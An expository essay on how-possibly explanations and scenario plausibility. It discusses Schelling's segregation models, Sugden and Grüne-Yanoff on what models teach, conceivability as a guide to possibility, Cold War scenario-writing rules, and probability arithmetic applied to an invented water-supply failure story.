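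In Dray's example, the fielder actually climbed the ladder. Philosophers of science now mostly use "how-possibly explanation" more loosely, for an account of how something could have happened, with no claim that it did happen that way. A listener at home who guesses that there was a ladder has given an explanation of this looser kind, and so has one who guesses that the fielder stood on a parked truck. Both guesses can be good answers to the claim that nobody could have caught the ball, even though at most one of them is true. So finding one how-possibly explanation is little reason to stop looking for others.

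### Schelling's line and checkerboard

*Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) examined how much segregation could arise from individual choices that were much milder than the result. In the 1960s, American cities had many areas that were nearly all white or nearly all black and few that were mixed. A natural inference is that most people wanted to live like that, or that someone made them. Schelling's alternative, which began with a line of stars and zeros, is one of the best-known how-possibly explanations in the social sciences. RAND sponsored the work and had already published it as a memorandum, *Models of Segregation* (1969).

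Schelling, who was an economist at Harvard, put 35 stars and 35 zeros in a random order on a line and gave them these rules:

1. A person's neighbourhood is the four nearest people on each side.
2. A person is content if at least four of those eight neighbours are of their own kind.
3. Starting from the left, each discontented person moves to the nearest place where they would be content, and the others make room.
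4. People who become discontented because of these moves get their turn in the next round, and this goes on until everyone is content.

At the start, 26 of the 70 people were discontented. After one round of moves, eight people were newly discontented, and after another, none were. The line then consisted of six solid blocks of 6 to 16 people each. On average, 81.5 per cent of a person's neighbours were of their own kind, although nobody had asked for more than half. Thirty people had no neighbours of the other kind.

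Everyone would also have been content if stars and zeros had alternated along the line, but people who start in a random order and look only at their own neighbours don't reach that fully mixed arrangement. Nobody in the model plans ahead or wants the solid blocks.

In a similar version on a board, Schelling scattered 138 stars and zeros over 208 squares and left the rest empty so that people could move. A person's neighbours are now whoever occupies the eight surrounding squares. When everyone wanted at least half of their neighbours to be like themselves, 43 people were discontented at the start. By the end of one run, five-sixths of the zeros' neighbours were zeros and four-fifths of the stars' neighbours were stars. The share of people with no neighbours of the other kind rose from about 10 per cent to about 40 per cent. When Schelling started from the same arrangement but moved people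 in a different order, that share reached two thirds.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. When people wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1, which Schelling called slight segregation. When people wanted half, the ratio was more than 4 to 1. He thought segregation rises steeply as the threshold goes from about 35 to 50 per cent. He explained that a higher threshold makes more people discontented at the start, that each of them moves to a place with more people of their own kind, and that these moves disturb more of the people who had been content.

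In *Credible Worlds* (2000), Robert Sugden reports that he tried the version of the model in Schelling's 1978 book on a computer, and that segregated neighbourhoods developed under any preference short of complete indifference. This is hard to reconcile with Schelling's 1971 figures, at least for two groups of equal size. It is safer to say that segregation is strong when people demand that half their neighbours be like them, and much weaker when they demand a third. The result also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. When stars outnumbered zeros by two to one, a demand for about a third was enough to raise the zeros' ratio of like to unlike neighbours from 1:2 to 2:1.

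Neighbours can end up mostly alike even when nobody in the model minds the other group. In another run, each person wanted three like neighbours in the eight surrounding squares and didn't care who, if anyone, was in the other five. Just over 75 per cent of neighbours still ended up alike. Schelling also tried a version in which people wanted mixture and would accept only so many neighbours like themselves. They needed many more moves to settle down, and the minority sometimes spread out in conspicuous lines.

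Schelling's board can refute the necessity claim that a sharply segregated neighbourhood must be the work of organised discrimination or of people who strongly want segregation. The board is sharply segregated without either cause, so the claim is false if the board counts as a possible neighbourhood. We also cannot infer people's wishes from a segregated map, because quite different wishes can produce similar maps. In the 1978 book, which Sugden quotes, Schelling wrote that such an exercise can at least persuade us that "certain mechanisms could work".

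The board doesn't show that this mechanism produced segregation in Chicago or anywhere else. Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he said he was not claiming they mattered less. He wrote that the line was "too abstract and artificial" to be a moving picture of people choosing houses. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has absolutely nothing to do with how racial segregation in America arose. That may go too far, since mild preferences could have helped keep areas segregated after other causes had separated them. But American cities had property deeds that barred black buyers and officials who refused to insure mortgages in black districts, and the checkerboard can't show how much of the segregation these caused.

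### Can an invented city tell us about a real one?

Sugden thinks Schelling was doing more than refuting a claim of necessity. If Schelling had wanted only a counterexample, he would not have needed to discuss real people choosing tables in a baseball camp's cafeteria. He included that discussion to convince readers that real people have mild preferences of this kind. Sugden reads Schelling as offering a possible explanation of real segregation, and asks how a model with so many false assumptions could support one.

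His other example makes the difficulty easier to see. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a market for used cars in which each owner knows how good their car is and buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Suppose that cars are worth anything from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and half as much again to buyers. At a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth $1,000 or less to them will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners, and so $750 to buyers, who will not pay $1,000. In general, at any price p within the range the cars on offer are worth on average

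(3/2) × (p/2) = (3/4)p

to a buyer, which is less than p. So nobody trades, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If owners knew no more than buyers, the average car would be worth $1,000 to an owner and $1,500 to a buyer, and they would trade at a price in between.

Akerlof's constructed case refutes the claim that people will always trade when both sides could gain. It does not describe real used-car markets, where people buy cars every day. Akerlof proved what happens in a market with exactly his assumptions, but he wanted readers to believe the much broader claim that differences in information reduce trade in real markets too. Sugden points out that this broader claim can't be deduced from what Akerlof proved.

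Sugden thinks the missing step is induction, or reasoning from observed cases to others. Someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit will expect it in Cleveland. Sugden proposes that people can reason in the same way from imaginary cities, if those cities are credible. He compares this with a realistic novel, where the characters never existed but readers can judge whether such people could exist and would act like that. Likewise, the assumptions of a credible model fit together and fit what people know about causes in the real world. Varying the assumptions also helps, because if segregation still appears on boards made of triangles or hexagons, the squares probably didn't cause it. But this only supports inferences from one model to other models, and something else has to connect the models to a real city.

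For this purpose, Cleveland's geography is probably more like Baltimore's than like a checkerboard's, although Sugden questions this. He himself says that the forces at work in Cleveland, "whatever these may be", are likely to resemble those in similar cities. Baltimore and Cleveland have much the same laws, banks and estate agents, so an inference from one to the other can succeed even if nobody knows which of these caused the segregation. The checkerboard contains only the causes that Schelling put into it, so anyone who wants to apply it to Cleveland has to know already that those causes matter there.

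Sugden might answer that real and imaginary cities share more than one feature. For example, the boundaries between groups shift over time in both, while the segregation remains. This adds some support, but only if other explanations would not lead us to expect it too. Organised exclusion that gives way street by street could also produce moving boundaries. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know what residents wanted, where they tried to move and who, if anyone, stopped them. Sugden defended his account again in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, this time with examples from biology as well as economics. In *Credible Worlds* he had conceded that no one has really succeeded in justifying inductive inferences. That is true, but it applies equally to good and bad inferences, so it doesn't help to decide whether this one is good.

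*Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, by the philosopher of science Till Grüne-Yanoff, makes a more modest case for models that do not represent any real target. Grüne-Yanoff thinks people learn from a model when it gives them good reason to change their confidence in some hypothesis about the world. Someone who was sure that sharp segregation requires strong prejudice should be less sure after playing with Schelling's board. They have learned something even if no city has ever worked like the board. He draws on the literature about how-possibly explanation to distinguish five ways this can happen, with examples from economics, biology, psychology and sociology.

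This fits the logic of a counterexample well, but two objections limit it. One is that somebody must have believed the impossibility claim, since a theorist can always invent a foolish claim and refute it. If everyone had already accepted that mild preferences could divide a city, Schelling's model would not have changed anyone's confidence. The objection does not apply to his model, because people did infer strong preferences from maps of segregated cities, and many still find his result surprising.

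The other objection is more serious. The people who held the impossibility claim were talking about real cities, where moving costs money and families care about schools and rent. They can say that a board on which people move for free is not a possible city in their sense. The board refutes the claim that segregation requires strong prejudice under any rules, which may not be what they meant. Grüne-Yanoff's account therefore needs some way to decide which possibilities are relevant, and this brings back much of Sugden's question about credibility. Relevance is a weaker requirement than credibility, though, because a model can be a relevant possibility without giving anyone a reason to think that real cities work that way.

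### Does imagining a case show that it is possible?

Every refutation by a constructed case depends on the case being possible, and often the only evidence for this is that people can imagine it. That evidence can be worthless. No fraction equals the square root of 2, but a novelist could write about a student who discovers one. If the novel never gives the two numbers in the fraction, readers will find no contradiction they can point to. To prove that there is no such fraction, suppose there were one, and write it in lowest terms as p/q. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even and p must be even too. If p = 2r, then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r² and q is also even. But p and q cannot both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms.

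Stephen Yablo, in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), still thought that imagination gives us some evidence of what is possible. On his account, to conceive that something is true, a person has to imagine a situation that they take to be one where it really is true, not just one where people believe it. By this standard, readers of the novel have conceived of a student who convinces everyone that she has found the fraction, but not of the fraction itself.

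Yablo also allowed that a person can meet the standard and be wrong. An ancient astronomer might have imagined that something destroyed the evening star and left the morning star unharmed. That is impossible, because both are the planet Venus, and the astronomer found it conceivable only because he did not know this. Yablo thought that a critic who rejects what someone claims to conceive should name a fact that makes it impossible, and show that the other person either didn't know the fact or didn't see what followed from it. Until someone does that, in his view, it is reasonable to go on treating the thing as possible.

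Peter van Inwagen was more sceptical in *Modal Epistemology* (1998). He accepted that people know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left, but he doubted that they can judge possibilities far from ordinary life, just as they can judge the distance of a tree by eye but not the distance of the sun. One of his examples is transparent iron. Someone who imagines a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for inventing it, and holding up something that looks like a lump of glass, has imagined only a speech and a clear lump. To imagine transparent iron, van Inwagen argued, they would have to imagine its physical structure in about as much detail as the physicists who study such materials. Hardly anyone who says that transparent iron is possible has done that.

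Van Inwagen largely accepted Yablo's account of what it takes to conceive of something, but he thought that people rarely manage it when the subject is remote from experience. In practice, the two differ over who has the burden of proof. On Yablo's view, a critic who doubts a case that someone has really conceived should be able to say what its author overlooked. On van Inwagen's, someone who proposes a remote case has given the critic no evidence to answer until they fill in the details on which the case's possibility depends.

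Both approaches are useful for scenarios, but at different steps. In the water-supply story, a generator fails during a storm. Generators have failed before, so it is fair to ask anyone who thinks this failure impossible to explain why. A scenario that depends on a new battery holding a hundred times as much energy per kilogram as today's batteries is more like the one about transparent iron. Describing the factory, the share price and the minister's speech at its opening does not help to show that the battery is possible. The author would have to say what is inside the battery, and a chemist could then work out how much energy those materials can hold.

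## How is the plausibility of a sequence of events tested?

Writers on scenarios have never agreed on a standard test of plausibility. Seyom Brown (1968), in *Scenarios in Systems Analysis*, a chapter of a RAND volume, admitted that analysts had no established doctrine even for creating scenarios. But much of the advice that he and others gave fits into one procedure:

1. Fix the starting conditions, the outcome and the constraints, and don't change them later without saying so.
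2. For each step, write down who acts, what they want, what means they have, what causes the step and how long it takes. A storm has no motive, but it still has a cause and a duration.
3. Check each step against the constraints, such as physical laws, budgets and what people in that position have done before.
4. Check the steps against one another.
5. Give the scenario to a reader who wants it to fail, and ask for its weakest link.
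6. Repair that link, then repeat the checks, because the repair may have spoiled another step or stopped the story from reaching the outcome.

In the water-supply story, the company has closed Station A and a storm knocks out Station B. Writing down the time of each event exposes a gap. Floods keep the repair crew from B's broken generator until the third day, but nothing in the story explains why the mains power stays off. A hostile reader at the electricity company may say that it usually reconnects a line within twelve hours, after which B could pump without its generator.

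The critic can repair this by making the flood deep enough to cover the substation that feeds B, which keeps the power off long enough. But forecasters would probably see a flood of that size coming several days ahead, and a sensible manager would put A back into service before the storm. This makes the first step less plausible. The critic can then add that when the forecast came, fitters had already taken A's pumps apart and found a cracked casing, and the nearest replacement was a week away. The city again loses its water for two days, and the story is better than the original.

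The procedure has no natural end, because it stops when the hostile readers run out of objections, and other readers might have thought of more. An author can also keep defending a bad story by answering each objection with another event that has to happen. DeWeerd may have had such stories in mind when he wrote that ingenious and artfully contrived scenarios seldom have any real merit.

### DeWeerd's rules

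DeWeerd's main rule was that nothing in a scenario about the future should differ from the present unless the writer explains what happened in between or what caused the change. He expressed the same idea as a ban on unexplained leaps and inner contradictions. He also banned "uninvented weapons", which seems too strict for a scenario set decades ahead. The main rule already covers them, since a writer who wants a new weapon has to explain how someone invented it.

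His more specific advice shows where he expected writers to cheat. If a country acquires nuclear weapons, its science and economy should be able to support them. If an ally breaks its obligations, this should serve its interests and, as far as possible, fit its earlier policy. Writers should not hand a crisis they can't resolve to the United Nations, as if a weak organisation could do what governments could not. They also should not explain every surprising decision as a miscalculation. DeWeerd accepted that some miscalculations occur in any crisis, but a writer who uses them without limit can get from any starting point to any outcome.

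He also wanted details of local conditions, because a step that looks routine may depend on someone's permission. When the United States landed troops in Lebanon in 1958, it learned that its NATO allies would not automatically let its aircraft fly over their territory, and it had to ask each country separately. A scenario in which the planes simply arrived would have left out a step where the operation could have stalled.

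deLeon (1973), in *Scenario Designs*, a RAND report on scenarios for war games, added advice about time. A scenario set in the near future leaves little room for radical change. In his example, a game about how a superpower would rearm after disarming on its own can't take place within three years, because neither superpower would have disarmed by then. He also criticised a well-known simulation by Richard Brody in which several countries acquired nuclear weapons simultaneously. In reality they had acquired them one after another. Each country's bomb might pass a check of its own, and the scenario could still fail when someone looked at them together.

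DeWeerd's rule is biased toward continuity, however, because it requires an explanation for every change and none for anything that stays the same. A scenario in which the alliances of 1967 survive unchanged until 2000 would need no explanation. Yet a long period without change needs a cause too. deLeon wrote that a Berlin crisis in 1981 might be very unlikely, but it was just as unlikely that Berlin would have no crisis for twenty years.

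DeWeerd thought that a scenario about the future could hardly ever be completely credible, and that trying to make it so was a waste of time. When the research required an incredible element, writers could put relevance ahead of credibility, as long as they openly admitted the departure from reality. For example, researchers studying how allies would share fuel in a long war would learn nothing about it if the players insisted that the war would end in a week. DeWeerd had seen players at research institutes spend the first few days of a game disputing the scenario before they began to fight the enemy.

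This is good advice for research on fuel, but a scenario that assumes a long war can't show that one could happen. Relevance can also become an excuse for writing a scenario to make a particular weapon or strategy look good. DeWeerd thought this dangerous, and deLeon explained how easily it could happen in a game, where the same person might write the opening, choose the criteria of success and lead the team that rules on every move.

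### Good enough for what?

Brown argued more generally that the parts of a scenario that matter to the question should meet the strictest standard, while the others can meet a looser one.

Brown imagined a field exercise to test how well certain fighter aircraft and surface-to-air missiles perform against enemy fighters. The exercise assumes that the enemy, Red, is as eager as its opponent, Blue, to fight for control of the air over the battlefield. Experts may think that the real Red would attack the missile sites first. Brown replied that the assumption need not be a defect, because the exercise tests weapons rather than Red's motives. But it would be a serious defect to give Red aircraft that no real opponent could build or afford.

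That is fair if the exercise measures only what happens once the aircraft meet, but less fair if someone uses the results to decide how many fighters to send to Europe, the kind of decision Brown had in mind. A political assumption can determine which physical conditions arise. For example, if Red would destroy the missile sites first, an exercise that leaves them intact may make the defence look better than it is.

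In Brown's other, clearer example, engineers want to know how much damage a missile system can survive. They can test it against extreme conditions without knowing why anyone attacked. It often doesn't matter that these conditions seem unlikely. "All they need be is not inconceivable", Brown wrote.

Planners who ask whether a new force would deter an enemy, or persuade it to stop fighting, need a different kind of scenario. Its politics must be realistic, because the answer depends on why the enemy attacked and how much it will risk. Brown wanted the writer to choose a general political situation that the writer expects to come about, which Brown admitted was a form of prediction, and to show how the particular events arise from it. Those events, including the war itself, can be unlikely.

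Brown argued for studying events that almost nobody expects because their consequences may be terrible and because preparing for an event can change how likely it is. He thought a Soviet surprise attack on the United States was unlikely, partly because the Americans could convincingly threaten to retaliate. Planners who ignored such an attack because it was unlikely might therefore fail to maintain that threat, making the attack more likely.

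Brown used the same reasoning to explain why some scenarios went out of fashion. Political analysts rarely got requests for scenarios of a massive Soviet march into Western Europe. Many planners thought such a march nearly inconceivable and believed that the threat of escalation, rather than the number of troops in Europe, would prevent it. On that view, studying the march would change nothing. People argued much more about smaller conflicts. In Brown's example, East Germans revolt, West German troops intervene and clash with Soviet forces, and the Soviets advance towards Schleswig-Holstein and block access to Berlin.

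He thought heated controversy of this kind was often a sign that a scenario was worth using, because it pointed to a danger for which planners had no answer. This is only partly right, because experts will also argue about a scenario with a missing step. A game may well teach them something when they disagree about whether a West German government would send troops across the border, but they should look up the answer if they disagree about whether the troops have enough fuel to get there.

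### Checking combinations

A careful reader can compare four or five steps from memory. For larger scenarios, analysts use a consistency matrix. They list the main factors in a situation and a few possible states for each. Then they rate how compatible each state is with each state of every other factor, and discard any combination that contains an impossible pair.

This matrix covers part of the water-supply story. A 2 means that two states can easily occur together, a 1 means that their combination needs a special explanation, and a 0 means that they can't occur together. The scores depend on the assumptions that the company plans maintenance for the dry months and that the only road to B floods in a storm.

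| | A running | A closed for maintenance | Crew reaches B the same day | Crew reaches B on the third day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No storm** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Storm with floods** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **A running** | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| **A closed for maintenance** | – | – | 2 | 2 |

Three factors with two states each give eight combinations. The 0 rules out two of them. Three of the remaining six contain a 1, including the critic's story, because it requires Station A to be closed during a storm. The critic therefore has to explain why maintenance was still going on after the dry months.

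With so few factors, the matrix mainly makes people consider every pair. It saves work when there are more factors. Ten factors with three states each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of states, so experts can rate the pairs and have a computer check the combinations.

Checking pairs can miss a contradiction among three or more events. Suppose the water company owns two mobile generators, and a scenario has one running at Station B, one at the hospital and one at the sewage works on the same night. Any two of these can happen together, but all three can't. A consistency matrix also leaves out the sequence of events. It can show that a storm and a closed station are compatible, but not whether the manager had time to reopen the station before the storm arrived.

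Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in 1966, asks how one event would change the probability of another. Its earliest version was a card game with a special die. In the later method, experts estimate the probability of each event, and then its probability if one of the others happens. The estimates have to fit together. Suppose an expert gives a 10 per cent chance that the road to B will flood this year and a 5 per cent chance of a long power cut there, and says that a flood would raise the chance of the power cut to 30 per cent. The chance of both is then

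0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.

Since the chance of a long power cut is 0.05 and the chance of one occurring with a flood is 0.03, a flood must accompany 0.03 / 0.05, or 60 per cent, of long power cuts. If the same expert also says that only one long power cut in five comes with a flood, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The arithmetic doesn't show which, and even consistent estimates can all be wrong.

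### Whose judgement?

A matrix organises people's judgements without improving them. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, found no agreed way of measuring plausibility, although writers treat it as necessary for a good scenario. He distinguishes its role in limiting which stories people take seriously from its role in helping them anticipate futures they had not considered. A judge who is good at ruling out stories may be bad at anticipating such futures.

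Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, tried to make the judgement more concrete. They call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", and they propose a set of indications for judging this, illustrated with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Asking for evidence, such as the generator's service record in the water-supply case, is better than asking whether a story feels right, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

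Ramírez and Selin object to the habit of choosing between plausibility and probability. They suggest several ways to combine the two, though they call their findings tentative. A mixed test would suit the water-supply story because an engineer might have a failure rate for generators of that type, but nobody has a comparable figure for the manager's decision to leave Station A in pieces.

People may not distinguish plausibility from probability. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, ran an experiment during the coronavirus pandemic. Some participants considered further waves of the virus in Britain, and others considered the British housing market. Depending on their group, they gave high and low values for outcomes such as the number of deaths that were extreme but still "probable", extreme but still "plausible",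 or "surprising". The "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, while the "surprising" values were more extreme. A follow-up analysis showed that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in similar ways.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two words mean the same to everyone, and choosing a number is a different task from checking a chain of events. More extreme values are not necessarily more accurate. Still, the result is awkward for planners who ask for plausible futures to get people to think beyond the probable ones. Derbyshire and colleagues think that people judge both plausibility and probability by comparing events with what has happened before. If so, a panel that calls a scenario implausible may be reporting only that it is unfamiliar.

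Plausibility gets harder to judge as a scenario goes on. People can compare the first step with the world they live in, but they have to judge the fifth in a world that the first four have changed. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Nordmann calls this "plausibility squared", a judgement about what is plausible in an imagined world whose own plausibility is in question.

deLeon suggested a practical test of credibility, which was whether the participants in a game accepted the scenario. This is easy to apply, but it tests the participants as well. He noted that experienced players might use their knowledge to reject a scenario, while inexperienced ones needed more detail and brought fewer preconceptions. Herman Kahn solved the problem of choosing a judge in his own way. Around 1963 he was offering $500 for a scenario that plausibly led to a general war between the United States and the Soviet Union.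 When Sidney Giffin, who wrote a book on crisis games, asked him who would judge the plausibility, he answered, "Me."

Even well-informed groups can disagree completely about whether a scenario is plausible. In *Politically Unthinkable*, Jeffrey Michaels describes the main war scenario of the Soviet Union and its allies, in which NATO attacked first. Western officials would have dismissed it as absurd, since NATO's members could never have agreed on such an attack. Soviet leaders took it seriously, even after NATO stayed out of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Anyone testing that scenario had to decide whether they wanted to know what NATO might do or what Moscow might fear. An American panel was better placed to answer the first question, but its answer could be badly misleading about the second.

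### A genre without politics

Michaels's main target is a whole class of scenarios. In stories about nuclear war, he argues, writers describe what the weapons would do and take the decision to use them for granted. Yet leaders of nuclear states have been through many wars and crises since 1945 without making that decision. He therefore asks four things of any such scenario:

1. What political aim do the leaders have, and why do they prefer nuclear weapons to other ways of achieving it?
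2. What has changed so much that they abandon a long-standing policy of not using them?
3. Who can give the order, and when do they decide?
4. What do they expect the world to be like afterwards?

He applies these questions to a scenario that American officials and strategists used for decades. In it, the Soviet Union launches a surprise attack on American missile silos, bombers on the ground and submarines in port, then threatens to destroy American cities unless the United States agrees to a ceasefire. In the Nixon years, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird used the scenario to argue for a system to defend the silos against missiles, and others later used it to argue for a new missile, the MX.

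Critics at the time mostly attacked the military steps. Less than a fifth of the American nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union were on land-based missiles, so thousands would survive on submarines at sea and bombers on alert. Supporters answered that Soviet civil defence could keep losses from American retaliation low. A 1977 American government study estimated that three days of evacuation could keep Soviet deaths below 20 million. But the United States would have noticed the evacuation, so the Soviet Union could not have both evacuated its cities and attacked by surprise. Someone who checked each step alone might have found both plausible and missed this conflict.

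The political steps were barely described. In the version Albert Carnesale attributed to the strategist Paul Nitze, Moscow tells the Americans to leave Europe or lose their cities. In 1975 the physicist Edward Teller proposed larger Soviet aims, such as confining American influence to the English-speaking part of North America. Michaels found no explanation of how killing millions of Americans would make their government comply. According to a 1982 draft briefing for President Reagan, there was "no way of predicting how such an attack might come to pass".

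Thomas Schelling, who helped run war games about Berlin in 1961, recalled that it was extremely hard to invent a believable story in which the two alliances reached nuclear war step by step without foolish mistakes on both sides. Carl Kaysen, who took part, said that whatever Schelling did to raise the tension, the players "damped it down". The players' restraint is better evidence that escalation is unlikely than an expert's opinion, because the players had to make the decisions themselves. But they knew it was a game, and they were not frightened, exhausted or responsible for real cities.

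Kahn replied to this kind of criticism that history is full of wars that would have seemed implausible as scenarios. When he told his colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, people found it too implausible. Michaels answers that policy has to start from how governments have behaved, so a writer who departs from the record must say what is new. He adds that calling the enemy irrational doesn't solve the problem, because the writer would then have to explain why another missile would deter an irrational enemy.

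The second answer is strong against people who use the scenario to justify buying missiles. Brown's distinction also supports Michaels. An engineer can test a silo against a surprise attack without explaining the attack, but Laird and the MX supporters were making claims about deterrence, and Brown required realistic politics for such claims.

Michaels's criticism shows that the writers left out necessary steps, but it doesn't show that no one could supply them. His questions weaken one route to a Soviet first strike less than the others. In it, Soviet leaders become convinced that the United States is about to attack, so they strike first to limit the damage. Michaels concedes that this motive makes more sense than the rest, at least in theory, but complains that Albert Wohlstetter, who suggested it in a famous article, described no circumstances in which it might arise. Michaels also reports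 that President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "between one in three and even". Kennedy may have been wrong, but someone in his position evidently found a path to nuclear war easy to imagine. As Kahn's warning about the fear of surprise attack implied, though, such a scenario might be a reason to make American forces look less threatening rather than to buy new missiles.

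Heath and Lane (2019), in *Science-Based Scenario Design*, found similar weaknesses in defence scenarios generally, including unsupported assumptions and implausibility. They attribute these weaknesses to a lack of guidance about non-military factors, and propose taking such factors from research on the causes of war. That research suggests, for example, that disputes tend to draw in other countries and that crises tend to come in series. They illustrate their approach with a hypothetical conflict between China and Taiwan. A hostile reader can check such a scenario against the pattern of past wars. Past wars are less help in checking a decision to use nuclear weapons, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

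### What Pearl Harbor can't tell us

Fellow officers dismissed Ridgway's Pearl Harbor scenario as too improbable without naming a step that would fail. They even called it a "possibility", according to his memoirs.

According to William Jones of RAND, whom deLeon cites, the Pentagon's war-gaming agency rejected two subjects proposed in 1961 as too unrealistic. They were Soviet missiles in Cuba and a war between China and India, and both happened in 1962. DeWeerd claimed that nearly every important crisis involving the United States since 1958 would have seemed incredible beforehand. He gave the example of China invading northern India and then withdrawing almost at once.

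These cases are not equally good. Ridgway and Jones describe rejections that took place before the events, although they told the stories afterwards. DeWeerd was guessing what people would have said if asked. Almost any real event looks improbable when described in enough detail, so examples of this kind are easy to find.

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a scenario rejected by informed people can't happen, but it doesn't show that their judgement is worthless. Suppose an agency considers 1,000 scenarios over the years and rejects 400. Eight of the rejected scenarios (2 per cent) come true, as do 60 of the 600 accepted ones (10 per cent). The agency's judgement is then quite useful, because the scenarios it accepts are five times as likely to happen as those it rejects. If 40 of the rejected scenarios had come true, the two rates would be equal and the rejections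 would carry no information. A historian could write about the same eight mistaken rejections in either situation. Telling the two situations apart requires a count of the rejected scenarios that never happened, which nobody writes about. Neither DeWeerd nor deLeon gives such a count.

Sometimes nobody proposes the right scenario. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany had spent three years planning for a crisis over Berlin, but the building of the Wall in 1961 caught them unprepared. Kennedy is said to have telephoned one of the planners to ask why none of their plans covered it. Stricter or looser judges would have made no difference, since they can only judge the scenarios they are given.

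History also exposes wrongly rejected scenarios much more readily than wrongly accepted ones. If judges reject a scenario and it happens, everyone can see that they were too strict, but a scenario that never happens may still have been plausible. The surprise attack on the missile silos never came, but that alone doesn't show that it was implausible. A list of famous misjudgements will therefore make informed people look too sceptical, even if they are too credulous just as often.

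The best protection is to write down which step a scenario failed on and why. A verdict of "too improbable" gives later planners nothing to check. If Ridgway's colleagues had recorded, for instance, that they doubted Japan would risk war with the United States, someone could have reopened the question as relations between the two countries worsened.

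## How probable is a plausible story?

A planner who records why a step failed can also record how likely each step seemed. The planner can then use two rules of probability to calculate how likely the whole sequence is, provided the estimates for the steps are accurate.

The conjunction rule is that several events together are never more probable than any one of them. Every year in which a storm cuts the power at Station B and the emergency generator then fails is also a year in which a storm cuts the power. So the pair of events can't be more common than the power cut.

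The chain rule gives the actual figure. For four events,

P(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁, E₂) × P(E₄ | E₁, E₂, E₃).

The left side is the probability that all four events happen. The vertical bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the fourth event given that the other three have happened.

### The water-supply story in figures

These are invented yearly figures for the critic's story about the water company:

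| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| A storm cuts B's mains power for more than two days while A is closed | 0.02 |
| B's emergency generator fails | 0.1 |
| Floods keep the repair crew from B until the third day | 0.5 |
| Reopening A takes more than two days | 0.4 |

The product is 0.0004, so the city would lose its water this way about once in 2,500 years. Yet nothing in the table looks far-fetched. The storm and the closure coincide about once in fifty years, and the least likely later step has a one in ten chance.

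The 0.02 already reflects a judgement about dependence. Suppose A is closed for a fifth of the year, and a storm cuts B's power for that long about one year in five. If their timing were unrelated, the probability of both happening at once would be about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But the company plans its maintenance for the dry months, which might halve that to 0.02.

With the flood, dependence works in the other direction and much more strongly. The road to B may be under water on only one day in a hundred, but the storm that cuts the power also fills the river. An analyst who put 0.01 in the table instead of 0.5 would get 0.000008, or once in 125,000 years, which is fifty times too low.

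Even the better answer is rough. If each of the four figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of sixteen, which puts the true value anywhere between about 1 in 160 and 1 in 40,000.

Adding detail to a story can only lower its probability. For example, the critic added a cracked pump casing to explain why nobody reopened Station A before the storm. If cracked casings cause a quarter of the slow reopenings, the story with the casing has a probability of 0.0001, a quarter of the probability without it. But the casing also makes the story more plausible. A scenario can become more convincing with each revision while its probability falls, and readers who then judge the longer version more probable commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

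### Can strong steps make up for a weak one?

DeWeerd contrasted scenarios with predictions of single events. One mistake invalidates such a prediction, but he thought a scenario's credible elements could make up for a weak element.

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. None of these factors can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the smallest of them. Suppose a story has five steps, four with a probability of 0.95 and one with 0.01. The average is 0.76, which may be why such a story feels strong, but the product is only 0.008. Five coin tosses are more likely to all come up heads (0.031).

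The rest of a story can make a weak step more likely. A road has a one-in-a-hundred chance of flooding on an ordinary day, but an even chance in the storm the story has already described. DeWeerd may have had something like this in mind, since he wanted writers to explain what caused each change. However, the step's conditional probability, given the rest of the story, already includes this increase. Credible events that have no bearing on the weak step don't make it more likely.

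His claim also holds for details that the outcome doesn't need. If the critic gives the repair crew a flat tyre as well as a flooded road, a reader who doubts the tyre can cross it out, and the flood will still stop the crew.

This may well hold for settings too. A city can use the story to practise handing out bottled water even if its generator is more reliable than the critic assumed, because the queues will be much the same whatever stopped the pumps.

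### One path and the outcome

The probability of 0.0004 is for only one story, and other stories could also leave the company's customers without water. Suppose there are fifty such stories, each with a probability of 0.0004, and no two can happen in the same year. Their probabilities add up to 0.02, so the city would lose its water for two days about once in fifty years. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of the steps in only one story would have missed 98 per cent of the risk.

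Adding the probabilities is exact only if the paths are mutually exclusive. If the fifty stories were independent instead, so that two could occasionally happen in one year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9996⁵⁰, or 0.0198, which is negligibly less than the sum of 0.02. Adding up stories that are versions of each other is a much worse mistake. The story with the cracked casing is one way the general story can come true, so someone who lists both counts the same disaster twice.

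The difference between a path and the outcome affects what the company should buy. Suppose a two-day loss of water costs £10 million. Counting only the money, a measure that blocks just the critic's story is worth up to £4,000 a year. Storage tanks big enough to supply the city for those two days would block all fifty stories, so they are worth up to £200,000 a year. A vivid scenario about a flooded road may lead the company to raise the road when it should build tanks.

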